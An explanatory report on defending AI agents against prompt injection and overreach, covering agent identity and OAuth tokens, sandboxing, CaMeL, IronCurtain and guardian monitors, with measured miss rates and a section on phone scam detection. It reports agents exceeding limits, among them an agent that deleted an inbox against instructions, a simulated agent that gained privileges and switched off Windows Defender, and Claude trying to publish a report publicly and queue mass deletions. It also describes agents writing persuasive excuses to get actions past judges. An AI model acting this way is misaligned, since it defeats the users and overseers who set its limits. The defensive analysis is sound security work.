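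None of these accounts explains how the attackers hijacked the tool, so the theft is not a confirmed case of prompt injection. The attackers may have planted text for the tool to read, or they may have typed commands into it from the infected computer, as its owner could have done. If they typed commands, the instructions came from an account that the tool was supposed to obey, and training it to resist injections would not have helped.

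According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, called the use of an internal AI tool a new aspect of the attack. Segal noted that the attackers did not need a language model for the infected installer, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials or the overly broad deployment permission. An ordinary remote administration tool with the same reach might have served them just as well. The AI tool did let them get from one employee's computer to two others. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and their access controls.

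## Identity, permissions and isolation for agents

Telling an agent not to do something doesn't reliably prevent it. Kaspersky's *Why AI agents need an iron curtain* recounts how the personal agent OpenClaw deleted every email in its owner's inbox, although the owner had told it to wait for confirmation. A firm limit has to be enforced outside the model, in the service that receives the agent's requests, in the machine the agent runs on, or in the program that carries out its plan. Such a limit still holds after a prompt injection succeeds against the model.

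### An identity for the agent

The quickest way for an office manager to connect an agent to her calendar is to give it her password. The calendar service then can't distinguish her actions from the agent's, so its log records both under her name. She also can't shut the agent out without changing her password.

An agent with its own identity has a separate entry in the company's directory and a secret key to prove that identity. SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities, can supply the key. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE among the standards that could serve agents. It also lists a standard for creating and cancelling identities across many systems at once, which could let a company remove an agent much as it removes a departing employee.

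The manager also has to delegate part of her authority. The usual standard for this is OAuth, which already lets people connect an app to an online account without sharing their password. The app instead receives a token, a short signed message that shows a service what its holder may do.

### One calendar request

Suppose the agent has to put Thursday's meeting in the company calendar. A simplified token for the job could contain five entries:

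| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| User | The office manager |
| Agent | Her scheduling agent |
| Service | The company calendar |
| Permitted action | Create events |
| Expiry | 10:15 today |

1. The manager signs in to the company's login server and agrees that the agent may create events.
2. The agent's software proves its own identity to the login server with its secret key.
3. At 10:05 the login server signs the token and sends it to the agent's software.
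4. The software sends the calendar the token and the details of the meeting.
5. The calendar checks the signature, looks for its own name in the token, compares the requested action with the permitted one, and checks the time. If everything is in order, it creates the event and logs both the manager and the agent.

The software around the model can attach the access token to each request, so the token never needs to be in the model's context. A prompt injection then can't make the model reveal it.

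A thief who copies the token at 10:06 has nine minutes to use it. The thief can fill the manager's calendar with false events, perhaps with malicious links, but can't read her appointments. The mail service will reject the token because it was issued for the calendar. Changing the permitted action or the expiry time would invalidate the signature.

These limits depend on each service making all the checks. A calendar that ignored the service entry would accept tokens meant for other services. If the manager withdraws her permission, a calendar that checks only the token itself will keep accepting it until it expires. The agent's software may also hold a longer-lived credential for fetching new tokens, whose theft would be much more serious. An extension to OAuth ties each token to a secret key, so a copied token is useless without the key. A payment token needs further entries, such as the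 payee and a maximum amount, because a thief with general permission to make payments could empty an account in nine minutes.

A hijacked agent already has a token, so it doesn't need to steal one. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that someone without its authority tricks it into using that authority. The agent that mailed a contract to a false supplier would have passed every check if its token allowed it to read and send mail.

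### The standards in late 2026

Many agents connect to their tools through a common format, the Model Context Protocol. Booth and colleagues report that the protocol uses OAuth as its main way of authorising agents and follows a draft of OAuth's next version. Their February 2026 paper, from the US standards agency NIST, proposed a project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

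In October NIST published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for every agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and for access that is minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. The principles also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and require a record of its actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

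The February plan covered agents inside a company and left out those from untrusted outside sources. If a supplier's agent writes to the manager's agent to arrange the meeting, that first stage offers no way to check whom the supplier's agent represents. The October principles extend to consumer uses, but developers still have to turn them into working protocols.

### Isolation

Isolation limits what an agent can reach. An operator can run the agent in a virtual machine that contains only the files for its task and can connect only to listed addresses. If the agent installs a malicious skill there, the skill has no saved passwords to steal and can't connect directly to the attacker's server. NVIDIA takes this approach in OpenShell, which puts the limits in the agent's environment instead of in the model.

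Companies also use isolation when they build software. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of ten practitioners who discussed cutting a build job off from the network once it has downloaded its packages. They considered this more reliable than judging packages by reputation scores or policy alone.

Every connection a sandbox leaves open is a possible way out, as OpenAI found when its sandboxed agents reached the internet through a package cache. An agent that handles mail must also be able to send it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that a sandbox does not prevent misuse of a permitted function, so an injected instruction can still make the agent send confidential data out in a plausible email.

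### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in March 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the design works. Applied to the office manager's request, it would run as follows:

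1. A planning model sees her request and the list of tools, but never the supplier's email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, looks up free times on Thursday, drafts a reply, sends it and creates the event.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program line by line and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and drafts the reply. The interpreter stores the draft without showing it to the planning model.
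4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it. Anything derived from the email inherits the email's label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed rules.

The hidden request for the contract now has no effect on the plan, because no line of the program searches for a contract and the quarantined model cannot search for one. The hidden text can still corrupt the draft, for example by adding a false statement. If the program took the recipient's address from the email, an attacker could also change the address, but a rule that allows mail only to known recipients would stop the message and refer it to the manager.

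The design guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which tool calls the program can make and in what order. Untrusted data can select between the program's existing branches but can't add new ones. The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, and protecting the data passed to the tools depends on well-written rules. The design also can't handle a request such as "do whatever the email asks", because the actions are then listed in untrusted text.

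CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an undefended agent when nobody is attacking. Researchers usually measure this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and chat tools. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared defences for GPT-4o in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. Without a defence, the model completed 83.0% of the harmless tasks, but 57.7% of attacks succeeded. The published figures for CaMeL, which they could not fully reproduce, were 53.6% of tasks and no successful attacks. Under attack, CaMeL completed 54.5% of the tasks and the undefended model 50.0%. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which would raise the cost of a task by about the same factor.

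Other tests gave lower scores. CaMeL passed 49 of the 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 when *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reran it. An adapted version that *SecureClaw* (2026) compared with its own defence passed 29, and none of the 629 attacks in that test succeeded. The rules account for part of the loss. With them switched on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking attempts in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), about half as many as the agent proposed there. Most of these papers were presenting rival designs, but the published figures also show a substantial loss.

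*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on professional tasks and found that CaMeL cut the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used CaMeL without any data rules, so a company that needs such rules should expect a larger drop.

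They also found that a planted instruction can pass from one agent to another even when each runs CaMeL. In one test, a coordinating agent had a second agent fetch job applicants' details from a database and a third send a summary to a colleague. A planted database entry asked for the details to go to an outside address. The coordinator included this request in its message to the third agent, whose planning model treated the message as a trusted instruction and added an email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. On a benchmark of 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate channels. None of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so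 a well-trained model may gain little against known attacks, and the guarantee is worth more against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because the planning model has to anticipate every pop-up and failed click without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), such plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still exploit the plan's branches. For example, if the plan included a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement disguised as one could lead the agent to a malicious site.

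### Plain-language rules in IronCurtain

Most users can't write code for the rules that such systems enforce. IronCurtain, an open-source prototype by the security engineer Niels Provos, lets them write the rules in English. One example in Provos's *IronCurtain* allows an agent to work freely on its local copy of a project but requires approval for any exchange with the shared copy.

A language model translates the text into rules for each tool. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026) describes further automated steps that generate test cases to find gaps and contradictions, compare the rules with the user's intent, and revise them. The rules are then fixed, so no model interprets the English text each time the agent acts. In Provos's example, the agent can view recent changes right away but must wait for the user before uploading them.

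The agent runs in a sandbox, and every tool request passes through a separate trusted program. That program first applies built-in limits, such as a ban on changing the rules or the logs. It then checks each part of the request against the user's rules and applies the strictest result. In one mode, the agent holds only a fake key for its model provider. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real one, so an attacker who breaks into the sandbox can't steal the real key there.

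The weak point is translating ordinary language into formal rules. Kaspersky questions how accurately software can do this, and notes that a separate environment for each agent takes extra computing power. Because the rules are fixed, a mistranslation has the same effect every time, which helps testers find it but also lets attackers rely on it. Provos says that IronCurtain can't prevent prompt injection and is meant to contain the damage.

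### Combined permissions and tired approvers

In the 2025 Sequoia Capital interview *Securing the AI Frontier*, Dan Lahav of Irregular advised companies to treat agents as a new kind of insider risk and give them identities with controlled privileges, but he called access management "only step one".

Lahav's main example is a simulation in which an attacker told a file-storage agent, through the company's chat system, to download a file. The agent was not allowed to download anything, and Windows Defender blocked the download. The agent then searched the files it could read, found a password to the company's cloud, and used it to gain more privileges until it could switch Defender off. The simulation was a toy environment, and it is weak evidence for Lahav's claim because better access management, such as using a short-lived token tied to a key instead of a password, would have stopped the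 agent.

Checking an agent's calls one at a time can miss unsafe combinations of permitted actions. Nikolaou and colleagues consider a security agent that may disconnect a computer from the network, but only after the incident team approves. If a hurried user tells the agent to skip the approval, each remaining call can still look acceptable on its own, so CaMeL's rules, which check one call at a time, can miss the violation. Their tool, CaMeLoT, checks the order of calls in the whole plan before any of them run. It caught all seven unsafe plans in their test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but they had designed the test to go beyond what CaMeL's rules can express.

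Somebody still has to anticipate each harmful sequence of tool calls. An agent with 20 tools can use three different ones in 6,840 orders. Booth and colleagues list a related open question: how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. Lahav is therefore right that access management isn't enough, although Irregular has a commercial interest in the steps that follow it.

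Many designs leave the doubtful cases to a person. The CaMeL paper warns of user fatigue, in which people start approving everything because they get so many requests. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when tired from jet lag. The evidence for agents is mostly anecdotal, but malicious requests may be too rare to keep people alert. If the manager receives 50 approval requests each working day and one in 10,000 is malicious, she will see about one malicious request in 200 working days.

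IronCurtain has an optional automatic approver to reduce the number of approval requests. It accepts an action only if the user clearly asked for it, so "push my changes to origin" is enough but "go ahead" is not. Provos concedes that it may sometimes approve the wrong thing. Tallam and Miller would let agents read harmless data freely, ask for a light confirmation before some changes to the user's own files, and require stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible outside the company. Email to outsiders belongs in the strictest group, so an agent that answers suppliers all day would still send many requests. Each request also has to show the recipient and attachments taken from the outgoing message itself, because a hijacked agent could describe an email with a stolen contract attached as a routine reply.

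## Security guardians for individual agents

A security guardian is an AI system, or a combination of AI and fixed rules, that monitors and protects one agent or one person. IronCurtain's automatic approver is a simple example. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, offer more elaborate guardians that approve or refuse the agent's riskier commands in the user's place. The investors and executives who made the idea popular had many more guardians in mind.

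### The 100-to-1 claim

At Sequoia Capital's AI Ascent conference on 2 May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that too few people in the room were thinking about security for agents. He also forecast that security agents would far outnumber working ones, according to two attendees in an interview that Sequoia recorded later that year. Sonya Huang, a Sequoia partner, remembered him predicting "orders of magnitude" more security agents, while Dan Lahav of Irregular remembered a ratio of 100 to 1. Neither recalled a calculation, so the ratio is an impression of scale and not an estimate.

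On 28 August 2025 Sequoia released *The $10 Trillion AI Revolution* (2025), a talk by another partner, Konstantine Buhler. Buhler named end-to-end AI security as an investment theme and suggested that each user or agent might have hundreds of guardians. Sequoia's accompanying article does not mention security, but its main argument is that complex systems past a certain size need highly specialised parts as well as general-purpose ones. Hundreds of narrow guardians would fit that argument better than one clever guardian. The two forecasts may not be independent, because the article says the talk was the basis of a conversation with Jensen Huang.

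Everyone involved has a stake in the market. Sequoia has invested in Irregular and was Nvidia's first outside investor, with $1 million in 1993, as Buhler and Huang recalled in Citadel Securities' *Nvidias Jensen Huang on AI the Next Frontier of Growth* (2025). Nvidia sells the chips that guardians would run on, and it worked with the security company CrowdStrike on SafeMind, an automated defence system, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Huang dismissed fears about AI, saying people were talking so much about cybersecurity "because the industry is getting ready to launch some products". The 100-to-1 forecast is equally open to the suspicion that it serves to sell products.

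### Gartner's category

The technology research and advisory firm Gartner coined the term "guardian agent". Gartner (2025) defined guardian agents as AI-based technologies that support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI, and described three roles for them. Reviewers check what an AI system writes, monitors track what it does so that someone can follow up, and protectors change or block its actions and permissions while it runs.

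A year later Gartner (2026) narrowed the term. Its analyst Meghan Hollis would count only tools that supervise other AI agents, which excludes an assistant that helps a person review text. The change makes Gartner's forecasts hard to compare. The 2025 forecast gave guardian agents at least 10% to 15% of the market for agentic AI by 2030. In 2026 the firm put them at under 1% of what businesses spend on agents and expected 5% to 7% by 2028, according to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026). Gartner also predicts that by 2029 guardian agents will let more than 70% of companies drop about half of the older security systems that protect their agents' activity. If guardians are to outnumber agents by 100 to 1 on a few percent of the budget, each one must cost very little.

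In February 2026 Gartner described existing deployments as mainly prototypes or pilots, according to an article in The Hacker News by Orchid Security, which sells identity controls for agents. That description was out of date within months, at least for coding. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that since version 2.1.283 every plan starts in auto mode, in which a guardian reviews the agent's actions. This guardian meets even the narrower definition because it supervises another AI agent.

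### What a guardian reads

Meta released an open-source guardian, LlamaFirewall, in April 2025 and uses it in its own products. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that scans incoming text for attacks, and AlignmentCheck, which uses a large model to check whether the agent is still doing what the user wanted. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review also use a large model as a judge, but their developers disagree about what the judge should read.

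| Component | User's messages | Agent's own explanations | Proposed actions | Results from tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AlignmentCheck | Yes | Yes, including its reasoning | Yes | No |
| Claude Code's classifier | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Codex's reviewer | Yes | Only what the user can also see | Yes | Yes |

Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta include the agent's reasoning because hijacked agents often state their intentions openly, for example that they are transferring money because a website told them to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argues for removing it, because an agent trying to finish its task can write a persuasive excuse, such as that the user implicitly approved the action earlier, and the judge may believe it. When Anthropic added the agent's text and the tool results, its classifier did worse at catching agents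 that had gone further than their users wanted. A version that read only the proposed actions missed the fewest of these, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. These tests don't settle whether to include the reasoning, since Meta was mostly trying to catch hijacked agents and Anthropic mostly overeager ones.

An attacker's text arrives in tool results, so a judge that never reads them is hard to hijack, but it also can't check facts. If an agent proposes to delete "job abc123", the judge can't tell whether the ID came from a search or the agent made it up. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer reads tool results and can make its own read-only checks, so it can look up the ID. But any instruction planted in those results then reaches the reviewer as well as the agent.

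### How it decides

Fixed rules are the quickest method. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a rules-only monitor that checks a whole run in a median of 7 microseconds, compared with the 3.6 seconds the agent's model spends on the run. Rules suit questions with definite answers, such as whether a command deletes files or an address is on an approved list.

Small classifiers are the next fastest. PromptGuard 2 has 86 million weights and takes 92 milliseconds to scan 512 tokens on an Nvidia A100 chip, while a version with 22 million weights takes 19 milliseconds. PromptGuard 2 detects the typical wording of an attack, such as an order to disregard all earlier instructions. Meta's first version was also meant to detect subtler attempts to change an agent's goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no access to the user's request. At a 1% false alarm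 rate, PromptGuard 2, with its narrower task, caught 97.5% of the attacks in a private English test set, compared with 21.2% for the first version.

Judging intent takes a large model, which is slower. In an example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, AlignmentCheck took 0.9 seconds on one step and 1.5 seconds on the next. Smaller judges were less reliable. In another example, the results of a shopping search contained a planted request to list saved apartments, and the agent obeyed it. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights correctly raised an alarm, but its explanation wrongly described the agent's latest action as a product search.

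Claude Code combines the methods so that few actions need the slow one. Reading and searching files is always allowed, and so are edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo. Everything else goes to a classifier, which judges it against more than 20 rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions and a description of the systems the user trusts. By default, the classifier trusts only the project the agent is working on. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

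### What it may do and where it sits

The mildest guardians only keep a log or raise an alert. Gartner recommends starting with these and later adding guardians that act, with people still auditing them. A guardian can also put a warning beside suspicious text, ask the user, refuse an action or withdraw a permission. For example, when auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any user-set rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code without review.

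A system can also undo actions that the guardian rejects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests its approver, CAPER, in a setting that rolls back rejected commands and gives the agent the reason for each rejection. This works for files on a computer, but not for emails that have already been sent.

An agent can continue its work after a refusal. Claude Code and Codex both give the agent the reason and tell it to find a safer way without working around the refusal. Both stop the agent after three refusals in a row. Claude Code also stops it after 20 refusals in a session, and Codex after ten within the last 50 reviews.

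Where a guardian runs determines which actions it can stop. Some run inside the agent's own program, as in Claude Code and Codex, and are easy to switch on but protect only that program. Others run in a gateway between agents and their tools. *guardscope* (2026) lists nine such gateways, including the LiteLLM proxy, which is part of a project that attackers poisoned twice in 2026. A company that puts its guardian in a gateway therefore has to protect the gateway too. A gateway covers many agents at once, but The Hacker News article warns that it gives a false sense of security if some teams bypass it. Cloud companies such as Microsoft check tool calls inside their own services. Platforms that collect logs from everywhere can monitor the most activity but often can't intervene.

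In all of these positions, the guardian checks the agent's request, not what the tool then does with it. The malicious mail connector postmark-mcp copied every message to its publisher, but the agent had only asked it to send an email, so a guardian that reviewed tool calls would have approved the request.

### One tool call

Suppose the office manager's agent has a guardian built like Claude Code's, and the forged supplier email asks for a copy of the current contract.

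1. The mail tool returns the email, and a small classifier scans it before the agent reads it. The classifier would mark a crude order to ignore all instructions, but this request is in ordinary business language and passes.
2. The agent proposes to search the mailbox for the contract. Searching changes nothing, so a fixed rule allows it.
3. The agent proposes to send a reply with the contract attached. No rule allows this automatically, so the guardian holds the call. It gives the judge the manager's request and the call itself, with the recipient, text and attachment, but not the email or the agent's explanation.
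4. The judge's quick pass flags the call.
5. Its slower pass compares the call with the request. The manager wanted an answer, a time on Thursday and a calendar entry, and none of these requires a contract. The judge refuses.
6. The agent receives the refusal and the reason, removes the attachment and proposes the reply again. The judge approves it.

The contract is still in the agent's context after the search, so the judge would also have to detect whether the agent quoted its terms in the body of a later message. If the manager had told the agent to send the supplier whatever he needed, the judge could treat that as permission. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated a vague instruction as consent to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) has not agreed to let it overwrite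 the project's shared history.

When one agent gives work to another, Claude Code's classifier checks the task before the handover, because the second agent sees the instruction as a request from the user. The classifier reviews the second agent's actions again before the results come back. This addresses the weakness that Peters-Gill and colleagues found in teams of CaMeL agents, though the classifier can misjudge a handover, an error that their separate channels rule out.

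### Measured performance of LlamaFirewall and rule-based monitors

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested LlamaFirewall on recordings of ten models working through the AgentDojo benchmark, once without an attack and once with an instruction planted in a tool's output. LlamaFirewall read each recording step by step. The table's last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The miss rate is the share of otherwise successful attacks that LlamaFirewall failed to stop, and the false alarm rate is the share of otherwise completed harmless tasks that it interrupted.

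| Guardian | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% | – | – |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% | 43% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% | 16% | 10% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% | 10% | 11% |

They call the loss of completed tasks modest, but the full guardian stopped about one successful task in nine. The test also somewhat favored the guardian. An alarm counted at any point in the run, so some attacks recorded as stopped may already have done their damage. All the attacks were of one well-known type, and none were designed to get past a guardian. On the other hand, the test used recorded runs, where an agent can't recover from a false alarm as a live one can. AlignmentCheck did better on Meta's own set of 300 harmless and 300 malicious scenarios, where it caught over 83% of attacks with 2.5% false alarms.

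Academic guardians built on rules favour speed over judgement. The monitor that needs 7 microseconds flagged 3.2% of 374 runs in which its designers had inserted a corrupted but correctly formatted tool call. It flagged 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the corruption, so it was no better than chance. The corrupted calls ran normally and broke no rule. More elaborate monitors, which check formal rules over a whole recorded run, catch most attacks, but *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a measurement in which they also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

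### Measured performance of the reviewers in coding tools

Anthropic tested its classifier on three sets of actions. The most informative set contains 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI tested Codex's reviewer on both real requests from its own staff and synthetic cases.

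| Reviewer | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% false alarms |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% missed |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| Codex | Requests that OpenAI staff had approved | 0.9% refused |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% missed |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% missed |

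The 17% comes from nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Codex's 0.7% miss rate covers injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, though they considered many of those cases too minor to block.

Neither company gives a figure for delay, but both limit it by reviewing few actions. In a typical 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. But the reviewer never checks an action that the sandbox permits, however harmful. OpenAI also reports that its testers misled the reviewer into approving commands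 it should have stopped.

Outside researchers found a much higher miss rate for Claude Code's auto mode. They tested it on four tasks in 128 variations, which differed in how many objects the agent might affect and how risky the surroundings were. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. This was partly because many actions never reached the classifier, but it also missed 70.3% of those that did. These scenarios focused on doubtful permissions, while Anthropic's 52 cases came from actions that its staff had refused or that someone flagged afterwards. The difference suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly a user has set the limits, and that other companies cannot safely assume a miss rate of 17%.

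*Ajar* (2026), another study of agent defences, found that auto mode's decisions also depend on what the user says. In the study, Claude Code proposed a series of tool calls, and auto mode blocked some of them. When the user's message contained the same instruction, auto mode allowed every call. Anthropic largely intended this, since people should be able to approve risky actions on their own machines, but it means that whoever controls the user's account also controls much of the guardian. The Binance attackers may have had that kind of control. Anthropic has since described "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets outside the company.

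Without an automatic reviewer, users often approve an agent's requests without reading them. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

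This is better evidence for approval fatigue than anecdotes. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose database is at risk. Anthropic also benefits if customers leave its agents running for longer. Its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

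### Lahav's disagreement with Huang

Lahav agrees with Huang that companies will need many agents whose only job is to monitor other agents. But Lahav understood the 100-to-1 ratio to rest on the assumption that "secure by design" will fail for AI, meaning that developers won't be able to build enough security into the models themselves. Lahav expects significant progress on building security into models.

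The best evidence on this point comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from the evaluation company Trajectory Labs in July 2026. It ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against several models, with and without their guardians. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With the guardian off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, or about once in 1,100 attempts, so the guardian had very few successful attacks to prevent. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without Codex's reviewer and 5.83% with it. The reviewer therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked, but attacks on the reviewed model still succeeded about 65 times as often as attacks on the unguarded Claude models.

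That supports Lahav, at least on prompt injection. But Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and the attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so they may have worked better against some of the tested models than others. OpenAI also updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Models that resist attackers can still do damage by trying too hard to help. Inside Anthropic, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another session, it tried to shut down roughly 2,000 running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode stopped both. Nobody had attacked the agent in either case, so resistance to injection would not have helped. Better training might reduce such mistakes too, but these happened at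 a company whose models had nearly stopped falling for injections. That gives Huang a good argument for having guardians, though not for having 100 of them.

Lahav also doubts that guardians can rely on the common method of learning what normal activity looks like and raising an alarm when something departs from it, because nobody yet has a clear picture of normal behaviour for an agent that chooses its own steps. Irregular instead puts models into realistic simulated networks, records what happens inside and around the model during an attack, and trains classifiers on the recordings. These classifiers learn only from attacks that someone thought to simulate, so they may miss others.

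## Security guardians for individual people

An agent's guardian checks only what the agent does, so it can't stop a caller from persuading the office manager to make a bank transfer herself. She also needs protection in her phone calls, text messages and conversations with AI assistants.

### What AI adds to fraud

Cloning a voice takes a few seconds of recorded speech and cheap software, according to *AI is supercharging money scams*, a Samoa News article by a finance professor. In one study it cites, listeners recognised an AI-generated voice about 60% of the time, not much better than chance.

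The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million out of $20.9 billion for all internet crime, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Fake investments accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Calls that use a relative's cloned voice to beg for money are the best-known AI scam, but they accounted for little more than $5 million.

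These figures are rough. AMAC's *AI Scams Target Seniors* points out that the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, whether or not investigators have confirmed its use. Many victims can't tell that a machine wrote the messages that deceived them, so the true total is probably higher.

People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported $352.5 million of the losses. Their losses averaged about $112,000 per complaint, compared with $28,000 for everyone else. They may just have more savings to lose, so the figures don't show that they are easier to fool.

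In a September 2026 notice, the FBI counted nearly 61,000 complaints over 19 months about people posing as police or other officials, with losses above $1.6 billion (Blessing, *Police and government impostors drew nearly 61,000 FBI complaints*). Some use AI to appear on video calls. The impostors keep victims on the line and forbid them to talk to family or the bank, so a warning from the phone itself may be the only one that reaches a victim in time.

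### One scam call, step by step

Google builds a guardian of this kind, called Scam Detection, into its Pixel phones. Google's *Use Scam Detection* and Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describe how it handles a call:

1. The owner turns the feature on in the phone app's settings.
2. A call arrives that could be a scam. The feature never checks calls with people in the owner's contacts.
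3. The phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes afterwards, so that the caller also knows the feature is on.
4. A model on the phone analyses the conversation as it happens and compares it with the way known scams unfold. Pixel 9 and later phones use Gemini Nano, a small version of Google's Gemini model, and older ones use simpler models.
5. If a scam seems likely, for example because the caller wants gift cards as payment for a delivery, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning. The owner can end the call or tap "Not a scam".

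A similar feature covers text messages, with different defaults:

| | Calls | Text messages |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Off | On |
| Conversations checked | Possible scams from non-contacts | Conversations with non-contacts |
| Where the analysis runs | On the phone | On the phone |
| What the phone sends to Google | No audio or transcript | The sender's details and recent messages, if the owner reports a conversation |

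The Stack adds one qualification: Google says it may also briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages to detect spam.

Not checking calls and messages from saved contacts protects privacy but leaves gaps. Scammers can fake the number that a phone displays, so a call that uses a clone of a grandson's voice and shows his number would probably go unchecked. In a romance scam, the victim may save the fraudster as a contact after a few weeks, and the checks on their messages would then stop. Google says that scammers often move a conversation to another messaging app, where Google's app cannot check it.

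### Accuracy and prevented losses

Google has published little evidence that its warnings work. It cites its own research and a survey of test users, and its *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a customer who hung up on a fake bank after a warning. The company also says Android protects people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but that figure counts everything Android blocked or flagged, including any false alarms.

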